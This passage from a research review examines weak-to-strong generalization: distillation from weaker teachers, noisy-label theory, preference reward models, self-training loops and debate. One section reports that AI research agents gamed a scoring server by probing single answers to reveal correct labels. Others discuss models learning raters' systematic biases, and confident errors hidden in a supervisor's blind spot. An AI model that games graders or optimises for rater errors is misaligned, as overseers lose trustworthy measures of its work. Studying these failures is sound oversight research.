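More recent methods avoid copying the weak model's answers. Many extend on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next word at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This works well when the teacher is better than the student, but a weaker teacher can make the student worse.

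Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, give a clear example. Their 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3%, and copying it lowered the student to about 50%. But reinforcement learning had raised that teacher from 28.5%, so it had learned something useful. The researchers kept only the change:

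Δ(y|x) = log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x)

Δ is positive if reinforcement learning made answer y to question x more likely. If the training reached the best policy for its reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, then Δ equals r(x,y)/β minus a term that depends only on the question. Δ therefore ranks the answers to each question exactly as the reward did. The student trained to raise Δ while staying close to its own starting point, and reached 63.1%.

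The additional information in this case came from checks on the small model's answers during its reinforcement learning. The two versions of the small model contain a record of those checks, which the student can use without copying the small model's weaknesses.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, similarly add the difference between two weak models to the student's own predictions, and train the student towards the result. If z stands for a model's raw scores for each possible next word, the target is

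softmax(z_student + α(z_better − z_worse))

where α sets the strength of the push. With a 4-billion-parameter expert and its earlier self as the pair, an 8-billion-parameter student rose from 17.0% to 51.8% across four mathematics benchmarks. The expert scored 48.8%, and ordinary distillation from it gave 46.5%. On programming, the student ended just below the expert, at 60.9% against 61.5%.

They also tried two off-the-shelf models of different sizes, which scored 14.9% and 1.7% and received no further training. Both were worse than the student, yet the student improved from 17.0% to 23.0%. The source of this gain is harder to identify. The difference between a small model and a larger one may indicate how predictions change with scale, and the student, which belongs to the same model family, could already have had the relevant knowledge in a form it wasn't using. If so, the gain is mostly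 in usable information.

In Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, the weak teacher has a smaller role. A program checks the student's answers, and this produces a gradient g, the direction in which training would adjust the student's scores. Let d be the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher, scaled to length 1. The method replaces g with

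g + λ(d·g)d

where λ is never negative. This amplifies whatever part of g lies along d and leaves the rest alone. If g is zero, the result is zero too, so the teacher cannot move the student anywhere on its own. If the checker's gradient points away from the teacher's direction, the adjustment pushes the student further away.

Students with 8 billion parameters matched their 4-billion-parameter teachers after 33–67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone needed, and then surpassed them. The checker supplies information about which answers are right, and the teacher mainly makes learning faster. Park and colleagues also found that the students' answers stayed closer in style to those of models trained with the checker alone than to their teachers' answers. This is good evidence that a weak model can help train a stronger one, but it is little evidence about a chain in which the weak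 model is the only supervisor.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents have also searched for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Liu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share findings. The student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

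Several of the agents' methods use the student's knowledge to correct the supervisor's labels. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's prediction by Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor's label favours answer A and the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such examples, while the student gives B a probability of 80%. The odds in favour of A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.58, so the corrected label gives B a probability of 63%. Another method, with a PGR of 0.62, uses a version of epiplexity. It measures how much the loss on each example falls during training, and softens the labels of the examples from which the model learned least.

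The 0.97 does not mean that weak labels were almost as good as correct ones, because the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. In some cases they changed the answer to a single example and checked whether the score went up, which revealed its correct label. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. But even honest trial and error draws on the correct labels, because the scores determine which methods the agents keep. Over 800 hours, this side channel could carry a lot of information.

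Testing on new tasks makes this less of a concern. The best method, with its settings retuned but its design unchanged, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen, Liu and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers think a better way of asking the model might have helped, because they only had it choose between A and B with a single token.

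### Many noisy labels, one rule

None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information the whole labelled set contains about the target, not how accurate each label is.

Suppose the target is a rule that answers yes or no for every item. The rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, so identifying it takes 10 bits. Any two candidates disagree on about half of all items. The teacher applies the correct rule but flips its answer at random 30% of the time.

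Each label then carries at most 1 − h(0.3) = 0.119 bits about the rule, where h is the entropy of a biased coin. Since 10/0.119 is 84.2, identifying the rule with near certainty takes at least 85 labels.

That is a minimum, and a simple method needs more labels. With 200 labels, the correct rule will match about 140 of them and a typical wrong rule about 100. The best-fitting of the 1,023 wrong rules will usually match only about 123. A student that chooses the best-fitting rule will therefore find the correct one more than 97% of the time. When it does, it answers every new item correctly, while its teacher is right only 70% of the time.

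The student has no more information about the rule than the 200 labels contain. It is more accurate than any single label because it combines all of them. A student that answered each item using only the teacher's label for that item could not beat 70%.

This works only because the student starts with a list of candidates. If every possible pattern of answers were equally likely, the label for one item would carry no information about any other. The student would be right 70% of the time on the items it had labels for and 50% on new ones. The list is the additional information, and a language model gets most of it from pretraining.

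Finding the rule also stops errors from building up along a chain. Suppose each student finds the rule and then labels data for the next student, with a fresh 30% of its answers flipped. With 250 labels per link, a student picks a wrong rule less than 0.3% of the time, so a chain of ten links fails less than 3% of the time. If ten links with the same error rate instead passed along the answer to a single item, the last model would be right barely more often than chance.

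### When the errors are systematic

Now suppose the 1,024 rules come in 512 pairs. The two rules in a pair agree on 70% of items and disagree on the other 30%, where one answer sounds much more confident than the other. One rule favours the confident answer and its partner the cautious one. The teacher makes no random errors, but on these items it always favours the confident answer, whichever rule is correct.

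If people want the cautious rule, this teacher is also right 70% of the time, but its labels can never carry more than 9 bits. A modest number of labels is enough to find the right pair of rules, and further labels do not help choose between the two. A student that fits the labels perfectly will be wrong on 30% of items, like its teacher.

The missing bit has to come from somewhere else. One reliable human answer to a disputed item would be enough. Pretraining could also supply it. If the student already knew that people never want the rules that favour confidence, it would consider only the 512 cautious ones. The correct rule would match 70% of the labels and the other cautious rules about half of them, so the student would still find it.

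Real supervisors' errors fall between these cases. A trained model's errors are not purely random, and it will often make the same mistake twice if you ask it the same question twice. The effect on the student depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern it can represent. If none of the student's candidate rules reproduces the mistakes, they act like noise even if they are perfectly repeatable. In support of this, Burns and colleagues found that students trained on weak labels did better when the labels' errors were harder to imitate.

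### Averaging out the teacher's noise

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization explain how a student can avoid some of its teacher's errors. If a developer trained the same kind of teacher many times on different samples of data, the teachers would share some errors and differ in others. Statisticians call the shared part bias and the varying part variance. A student that predicted the average of these teachers would have their bias but not their variance.

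In Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, this becomes an equation if the loss is squared error. Let f be the teacher's prediction and f′ the student's. If f′ is the average of all the teachers that could have produced this student, then

student's error = teacher's error − E[(f′ − f)²]

If the teacher's average squared error is 10 and the average squared difference between teacher and student is 4, the student's error is 6. The paper proves an inequality of the same form for a broad class of losses, with an added term that grows as the student moves away from the average teacher. In a ridge regression example, this term vanishes when the student is large enough.

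A student can approximate an average of many teachers even when it has seen only one. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen, in linear regression on inputs that vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions quickly and the low-variance ones slowly. The noise from the teacher's own training is spread over many directions, and the student can learn the high-variance directions without absorbing much of the noise in the low-variance ones.

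Here the additional information is in the unlabelled inputs, which reveal the strong directions. It is useful only if the target depends mainly on those directions. If a rare detail determines the right answer, the same process will filter out the detail along with the noise. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every teacher of this kind shares, such as favouring confident answers.

### What pretraining contributes

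Pretraining narrows the search before the student sees any labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which the correct answer for an input x is f(v·x). The function f is known, and the student must find the direction v in d-dimensional space. If d is 10,000, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with v. For the difficult functions the paper considers, training from such a start on a number of examples proportional to d makes essentially no progress, even if every label is correct.

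They represent pretraining as a search for the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to v, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the correct direction despite the teacher's errors. Its expected squared distance from v then falls towards a level of at most

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ is the step size, G limits the random fluctuations in training, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v, and φ measures how far the teacher's errors can distort that pull. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second, so the teacher's systematic error determines how close the guarantee can get.

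The guarantee is quite narrow. For the three functions that Yao, Wang and colleagues work out, the student must start within 0.6° to 6.1° of the correct direction, depending on the function, although in simulations it could start about 50° away. Even for the widest of these regions, the theorem requires φ to be no more than about 5% of μ. The theorem also shows only that the student stays inside the region, so the student will be closer to v than a teacher outside the region, but not necessarily closer than a teacher already inside.

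Their experiments with language models are stronger evidence. They trained a linear layer on top of each of 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, using labels from a supervisor with about a billion parameters. The tasks were to judge which answers people would find helpful or harmless. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints could not beat the supervisor, but later ones could, and the gains eventually levelled off. The best predictor of success was how easily a linear reader could find the relevant concept in the checkpoint's activations. It predicted success better than pretraining loss did.

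Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish more explicitly between what the student learns from pretraining and what it learns from the teacher's labels. In their model, the true reward is a sum of terms, one per task, and each term depends on a single direction. Pretraining gives the student an s-dimensional subspace that contains the direction for a given task, and the teacher's labels identify the direction within that subspace.

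The number of labels the student needs grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on the full dimension d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same rough estimate, training the teacher would take about 10 billion examples for a function of moderate difficulty. Awano and Suzuki also show that, under some conditions, the student keeps what it had learned about other tasks, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can erase it.

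The student outperforms the teacher as a general reward model because it can perform many tasks and the teacher can perform only one. The student gets the subspaces and the other tasks from pretraining, and one direction from the teacher. The theorem does not guarantee that the student's error on the teacher's task will fall below the teacher's own.

### Too few labels to copy the teacher

A student can also outperform its teacher without any advantage in knowledge or size. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) considers a teacher and a student that are both linear models with the same features and training rule. Both train until they fit their data exactly, with no explicit protection against overfitting. The only difference is that the student learns from m new inputs labelled by the teacher.

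If m is smaller than the number of features, the labels do not determine all of the student's coefficients, and the training rule picks the smallest coefficients that fit. The student therefore keeps only part of the signal and noise that the teacher learned, and it outperforms the teacher if it loses more noise than signal.

A simplified calculation shows why an intermediate number of labels can be best. Suppose a student that misses the signal completely has 100 units of squared error in the strong directions and 1 unit in the weak ones. The teacher has the full signal, but its noise adds 5 units of error in the strong directions and 15 in the weak ones, for a total of 20. If a random projection keeps a share q of a group of directions, the expected error for that group is (1 − q) × (error from missing the signal) + q × (error from noise).

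| Labels from the teacher | Share kept, strong directions | Share kept, weak directions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 50% | 5% | 54.2 |
| An intermediate number | 98% | 30% | 12.1 |
| Enough to copy the teacher | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |

In the full theory, the values of m that help depend on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next and on how noisy the teacher's data were. They can form a single interval, two separate intervals, or every m smaller than the number of features. When the student has more features than the teacher, in some cases more labels always help, provided the student is large enough. Zeinalpour and Najafi summarise this as filtering by whichever is scarcer, labels or features.

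This is the clearest case of a student improving while it loses information. Training computes the student from the teacher's coefficients and random inputs unrelated to the target's coefficients. By the data processing inequality, the student can't have more Shannon information about the target than the teacher, and it usually has less. Its error is still lower than the teacher's because the training rule favours patterns that tend to be real. Anyone who had the teacher's coefficients and knew where the signal was likely to be could have made the same correction directly. The correction relies on an assumption about what targets are usually like, and it improves the student only if that assumption is right.

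### Perfect imitation

All these gains require the student to disagree with its teacher. A student's accuracy cannot exceed the teacher's accuracy plus the share of items on which the two disagree. With the 1,024 rules, the teacher is right on 70% of items, and the student disagrees with it on the other 30%.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version for models that output probabilities. The student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times √D, where D measures how much their predictions differ. If the student has unlimited data and fits the teacher perfectly, D goes to zero and the student's error equals the teacher's. Burns and colleagues similarly say that PGR should fall to zero with infinite data and ordinary training.

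In the example of the 1,024 rules, more labels always helped, because no rule on the student's list could reproduce the teacher's random flips. A large neural network can represent many more rules. A weak model's answers, including its mistakes, are a fixed function of the input, and a large network should be able to learn that function with enough examples.

There is evidence that this happens in practice. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall before it had finished one pass through the training data. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study of language-model distillation in which additional labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage. But Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having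 more capacity to copy them. With limited data, the correct concept seems to be easier for a strong model to learn than a weaker model's misunderstanding of it.

Disagreeing with its supervisor doesn't by itself make a student better, since the student may disagree where the supervisor is right. The confidence term helps because it encourages the student to disagree where it is confident in a different answer, and that confidence comes from pretraining. The term will hurt performance on questions where the student is confidently wrong.

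The simplest way to prevent perfect imitation is to stop training early, but this requires choosing when to stop. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment, as judged by the correct labels, raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student did best on held-out weak labels raised it by only about 5 points. The other 10 points depended on information that the weak supervisor did not have.

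## Whether weak-to-strong gains hold for human preferences

Most of these gains come from tasks with known answers. A program can check a mathematics solution, and a chess engine can find the best move. For human preferences, the only labels are people's choices, which may be noisy or consistently wrong. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students gained little on preference data, even though the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. It is unclear whether even these small gains would carry over to other raters.

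### Reward models on unfamiliar preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether weak-to-strong gains hold for human preferences. They used six datasets of paired chatbot answers, three on helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of the training pairs with the dataset's own labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and they trained a larger reward model, the student, on those labels. The teachers had 1 billion parameters (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen), and the students had 8 billion.

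They tested each student on its source dataset and then, without further training, on the other two datasets in the same category. The ceiling was a model of the student's size trained on the source dataset's own labels. The table averages the paper's accuracy figures for students with ordinary training.

| | Source dataset (12 tests) | Other datasets (24 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's gain over teacher, percentage points | 1.2 | 2.4 |
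| Ceiling's gain over teacher, percentage points | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Share of the total gap recovered | 54% | 68% |
| Tests in which the student beat its teacher | 9 | 22 |

According to the paper's abstract, students can appear successful on their source dataset and then fail to transfer. This happened in some pairings, but on average the gains persisted after the shift.

Accuracy often fell sharply when students were tested on a different dataset. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% there and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Across the shifted tests, ordinary students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained directly on the test dataset. Strong models trained on the source dataset's own labels scored 5.2 points below it, so most of the gap comes from changing datasets rather than from weak supervision. Weak labels lowered accuracy by only another 1.15 points, slightly more than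 the 1.01-point loss on the source datasets.

Some of it probably reflects real disagreement about what makes a good answer. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer lengths and labeling instructions, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. The strong Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, slightly below the small teacher's 59.4%.

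Le and colleagues also added a penalty for moving the student's internal activations away from those of the pretrained model. Weak labels lowered scores on the shifted tests by 1.15 points without the penalty and by 0.23 with it. Ordinary training may replace some of what the model learned about good answers in pretraining with the quirks of one dataset, but the researchers caution that they have not isolated the cause.

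In these experiments, the supervisor labelled data similar to its training data. People supervising a more capable system may have to judge things they have never seen before. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training supervisors on ordinary photographs and having them label corrupted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor.

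They also developed a method that combines several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one, starting with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. In one test, the supervisors had learned to judge helpfulness and then had to judge harmlessness. They report a 33% improvement over the best alternative method in their preference tests, but GPT-4o judged the answers, so this measures one model's preferences rather than people's.

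### Confident errors the supervisor misses

Average accuracy can hide errors that a supervisor cannot catch. If the supervisor is confident that answer A is better and the student is confident in B, a developer can see the conflict and investigate, but if the supervisor is close to 50/50, there is no clear conflict to prompt a check of the student's answer.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often this happens. Their confidence score is

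C = σ(ℓ(preferred answer) − ℓ(other answer))

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that a model gives an answer, "preferred" means preferred by the human rater, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. An error falls in the supervisor's blind spot if the student's C is below 0.25 while the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper calls these errors "deception", but the measure concerns only confidence and does not show any intent to deceive.

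The supervisor was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the student had 8 billion parameters. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from each of two safety datasets. They trained the supervisor on human labels for a third of the pairs, had it label another third for the student, and used the rest for testing. Each model learned either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning (RL) against a reward model. The table shows blind-spot errors as a share of all the student's errors.

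| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | RL | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RL | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RL | RL | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same supervisor, students trained by reinforcement learning always had a larger share of these errors. But a different supervisor led to the most of these errors on each of the two datasets, so you can't predict the problem from the student alone.

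Osooli and colleagues suggest using the variance of the student's confidence scores as a warning sign of blind-spot errors. Across the eight combinations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. Some of this correlation may be automatic, since a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 has low variance and cannot make a confident error.

A more serious problem is that the students disagreed with the human labels on 47% to 56% of test pairs, about what guessing would produce. This may be partly because the score measures how likely a model is to write an answer, not which answer it would judge better. Either way, we can learn little from these results about a student that has become more capable than its supervisor. Cases where the supervisor is unsure and the student is confident are also where a better student should help most. To know whether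 that confidence is dangerous, we would need to know how often the student is right in those cases, which we can't learn from a measure that counts only errors.

### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the most accurate of several possible supervisors can be the wrong one for a developer to choose, because a student does not inherit all of its supervisor's errors.

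Their proof covers students that are linear in their training labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen model, with squared error as the loss. In the simplest case, the student keeps whatever part of the labels it can represent and discards the rest. If e is the supervisor's error, split it into e₁, the part the student can represent, and e₂, the part it cannot. Then

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

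student's error = A + ‖e₁‖²

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor exactly when ‖e₂‖² is greater than A.

In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a student with A = 2 and a supervisor whose error is 4 units of one kind and 1 of another. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger part.

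Suppose one supervisor judges human preferences correctly 70% of the time, and its mistakes follow no pattern the student can represent. A second is right 80% of the time, but all its mistakes favour the longer answer. A student can easily learn to favour length, so it may stay at 80% when trained by the second supervisor and get well above 80% when trained by the first.

Unlabelled data is not enough to determine which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two situations that have different targets but the same supervisor and student outputs on every input, so no procedure can distinguish them without correct labels. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other.

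Choosing between supervisors takes far fewer correct labels than training a student from scratch might. For the best weighted mixture of m supervisors, the expected excess error is at most (m − 1)v²/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v² bounds their average squared size. With nine supervisors and 800 labels coded as +1 or −1, the bound is 8/800, or 0.01. It doesn't depend on the size of the student, but it assumes enough unlabelled data to know each candidate student's predictions exactly. The labels also have to be right on average. If people's labels share a bias, this method will choose the supervisor that best reproduces it.

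It is unclear how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value to the student in practice. In synthetic data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.34 when the supervisor's errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly. Li and Cai ran no experiments on language models or real preferences. Jeon and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between supervisor and student performance in their experiments. I would therefore still start with the most accurate supervisor, but check whether its mistakes follow a pattern that a student could easily learn.

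### Scoring students against human labels

All of these preference experiments score the student by its agreement with a set of labels. If the labels are sometimes wrong, a student that has improved on the raters can get the same score as one that has drifted away from them.

Suppose the labels match what people would endorse on reflection in 80 of 100 comparisons, and in the other 20 a confident tone misled the raters.

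- Student A gives the reflective answer every time. It agrees with the labels on 80 comparisons.
- Student B falls for the same 20 confident answers, and also gets 20 of the other comparisons wrong. It agrees with the labels on 80 comparisons too, but only 60 of its answers are right.
- Student C copies the raters exactly. It agrees on all 100 and is right on 80.

If the supervisor agrees with the labels 70% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, students A and B both have a performance gap recovered of 0.5. Student C scores 1.5, although student A is better.

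More generally, let r be the share of labels that are right and s the share the student agrees with. If r + s is at least 1, the student's true accuracy can be anywhere from r + s − 1 to 1 − |r − s|. With r and s both at 80%, the range is 60% to 100%. More test labels of the same kind will give a more precise estimate of s but will not narrow this range.

Results from Le and colleagues show this ambiguity. In one of their methods, the strong model writes out reasons based on general principles, and the weak model uses them to choose labels. With HelpSteer3 as the source, a Qwen student trained this way scored 64.2% on HelpSteer3, far below its teacher's 75.7%. But on Anthropic Helpful it scored 67.6%, while the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels scored 58.4%. It also did slightly better than that model on UltraFeedback. The student had moved away from one group of raters and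 closer to two other sets of labels. These gains don't make the method reliable, since on the harmlessness data its students scored below their teachers in 7 of 12 shifted tests.

The performance gap recovered is also hard to interpret when the gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling was 88.05%, a difference of about one test pair in 1,222. A student that scored 89.20% therefore recovered 1,538% of the gap. This figure is so large mostly because the denominator is tiny, so it is better to report the accuracies as well.

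### Whether students learn the preference or the raters

There is a good case that a model can learn preferences the way it learns any other concept. If pretraining has already taught it the concept, the labels only need to identify it, and random mistakes should matter little. An image classifier can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

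The opposing case is that raters' mistakes are systematic. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, examines a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". For example, one participant recalls that queues took up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memory of it. Someone who rates such days afterwards will consistently underrate the misery of queueing. If errors are predictable in this way, a model that predicts ratings as well as possible will predict the errors too.

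That participant expects an AI to learn a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. The worry is that it will also learn to predict the ratings, and that training will favour the predicted ratings over the concept wherever the two differ. On this view, small errors throughout the ratings would be fine, but large errors in some situations are dangerous, because a system that optimises for the ratings will seek those situations out.

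The other participant replies that a model early in training will not yet have a detailed picture of the rating process. It might first learn simpler ideas, such as not harming people, and these could persist. A huge and varied set of examples might also determine every feature of the concept that people care about, even if its boundaries stay unclear. The participants mainly disagree about whether the simpler ideas would survive once the model understands its raters.

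The two cases predict different things:

| What to look at | If the preference is easier to learn | If the raters' errors are easier to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Larger students, same labels | They depart from the raters more often where the raters are wrong | They copy the raters' errors more exactly |
| Students of raters with different biases | Their judgments converge | Each keeps its own raters' bias |
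| Harder optimisation for the student's score | Careful judges continue to approve of the results | The score rises while careful judges approve less |

The evidence is mixed. Larger students tend to copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which supports the view that the right concept is easier to learn. But those mistakes came from a small model and may be harder to imitate than human ones.

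The transfer results from Le and colleagues seem to support the same view, but they can only reveal errors that the datasets do not share. In each of the three helpfulness datasets, the preferred answer was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. A student that had learned to favour length would keep that advantage across the datasets, and its gain would look like a better understanding of helpfulness.

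I think whether weak-to-strong gains hold for human preferences depends on the kind of error raters make. Many raters prefer longer or more confident answers, and that bias is simple, so a student model will probably learn it. One rater's confusion about a particular tax rule is much harder to learn than the rule itself, especially for a model that has read the tax code.

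## What happens when no new human information enters

A supervision chain is closest to a game of telephone when a model trains only on its own output. The model starts with what it learned in pretraining, but it gets no new labels and never returns to the original human text. The data processing inequality then limits every round of training.

### Closed and open loops

Li and colleagues call a training loop closed if everything that shapes the next model comes from the current model and chance. Let Θₜ be the model after round t and Dₜ the data it generates. If the next model learns only from Dₜ, then

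V → Θₜ → Dₜ → Θₜ₊₁

is a Markov chain, so I(V;Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V;Θₜ). No number of rounds can give the model more information about the target than it started with.

A loop is open if training also uses an outside signal S that adds information about the target. S might be the results of running a program, a fixed set of rules or a frozen judge. The earlier bound for a link with an outside signal then applies to each round:

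I(V;Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(V;Θₜ) + I(V;S|Θₜ)

The last term is the information the current model could still gain from the signal, which runs out if the signal never changes. Suppose a frozen judge has 5 bits of information about the target that the starting model lacks. Every later model depends on the target only through the starting model and the judge, so the total gain is at most 5 bits, however many rounds training lasts. The judge can restore information that an earlier round overwrote, but gaining more than 5 bits requires a new signal, such as test results for new programs.

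Random sampling adds no information about which answer is correct. Suppose a model gives each of eight possible answers to a question equally often. Training it on a thousand of its own answers will, at best, leave that distribution unchanged. But if an outside checker discards every wrong answer, the remaining data identify one answer in eight, which is 3 bits of information. Those bits come from the checker, though sampling makes it likely that the thousand answers include the correct one.

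Zenil and colleagues make the same point using the training loss. If Q is the current model's distribution and R is the next model's, R's expected log loss on samples from Q is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). The divergence D is zero only when R equals Q, so perfect training on a model's own samples produces an exact copy of that model.

Training on a finite sample is worse than copying. Suppose you draw N answers from a model and use their frequencies as the next model's probabilities. Zenil and colleagues show that the chance of two randomly drawn answers differing then shrinks by a fraction 1/N per round, on average. With 100 samples per round, that chance halves in about 69 rounds, and eventually every answer is the same.

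Chance partly determines which answer takes over. An answer's expected share stays the same from round to round, so an answer that starts at 60% has a 60% chance of taking over. If the correct answer to every question starts at 60%, you could at first get every question right by picking the model's most common answer. After one answer has taken over on each question, only about 60% are right, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

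Sharpening would do much better here, and it needs no outside signal either. Li and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that synthetic data improves a model only in an open loop, because their bound does not rule out gains in usable information.

### A judge trained on its own verdicts

A signal stops being external if it changes along with the model. If a developer keeps retraining a judge on the student's outputs and the judge's own past verdicts, its new verdicts increasingly depend on the state of the loop, and I(V;S|Θₜ) shrinks towards zero.

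Random noise in a fixed judge is much less harmful. Li and colleagues had one judge score 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each. Only 24% of the answers received the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Reinforcement learning with this judge still produced a model that generalised well, apparently because the inconsistencies went in different directions and averaged out. If a judge's standards drift steadily in one direction, the errors accumulate instead.

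Li and colleagues saw this kind of drift in ongoing work on a model that judges instruction-following. In one version, the judge had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, such as a concise reply, and then decide whether the answer complied. It was never given the true requirements. The researchers repeatedly trained the judge on its own earlier outputs while keeping the evaluated answers the same. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although its critiques looked plausible at each step.

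A verdict cannot carry more information than its entropy. If a judge accepts 10% of answers, each verdict carries at most 0.47 bits, and if it accepts 1%, the maximum is 0.08 bits. A student that sees only the verdicts therefore learns very little from each one when the judge rejects nearly everything.

The inequality doesn't predict that a judge will become stricter, although Li and colleagues describe the result as exactly what it predicts. A judge that accepts everything is just as uninformative, and *Soft-SVeRL* describes this failure. It is also unclear whether the information was lost or only hidden. The judge may have become stricter while still giving good answers a higher probability of acceptance than bad ones, in which case lowering the threshold would recover much of the information. Li and colleagues report no accuracy figures that would settle this.

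They also cite a system from Anthropic in which one agent does the work and a separate, fixed agent evaluates it. This system did much better than single agents that evaluated their own work. But the comparison also changes who does the judging, so it can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the judge fixed.

Freezing a judge prevents it from drifting with the student, but its verdicts can still become outdated. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less over time with the human policy it is meant to apply, which can happen when users start sending different kinds of requests. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the judge's prompt could restore performance.

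### Loss of evidence in debate

*The Reasoning Trap* is about a loop in which no training takes place. Several copies of a model read some evidence and write arguments, then respond to one another's arguments in later rounds without seeing the evidence again. Shin gives four conditions under which the inequality applies:

- all the copies share the same parameters
- the evidence appears only at the start
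- each round depends only on the previous round's output and the parameters
- the procedure for combining outputs treats every copy alike.

Shared parameters and equal treatment are not necessary. If two different models debate and neither repeats a detail from the evidence, that detail is lost from the debate unless one of them retains it from pretraining.

To measure the loss, Shin had a language model split each argument into single claims. A claim scores zero if no passage in the evidence implies it. Otherwise, its score reflects how similar it is to the best-matching passage. The argument's support score is the average of its claims' scores. The main experiment used GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims against research abstracts. The table shows six of the 16 conditions.

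| Method | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| DebateCV, a debate format | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate settled by majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Debate with document retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| Self-questioning without returning to the evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Questioning with repeated checks of the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

The DebateCV setup kept 88% of its accuracy while support fell by 43%. Shin's explanation is that the models had often learned the right verdict in pretraining, so they could keep the verdict even as the debate replaced the reasons for it with whatever the group agreed on.

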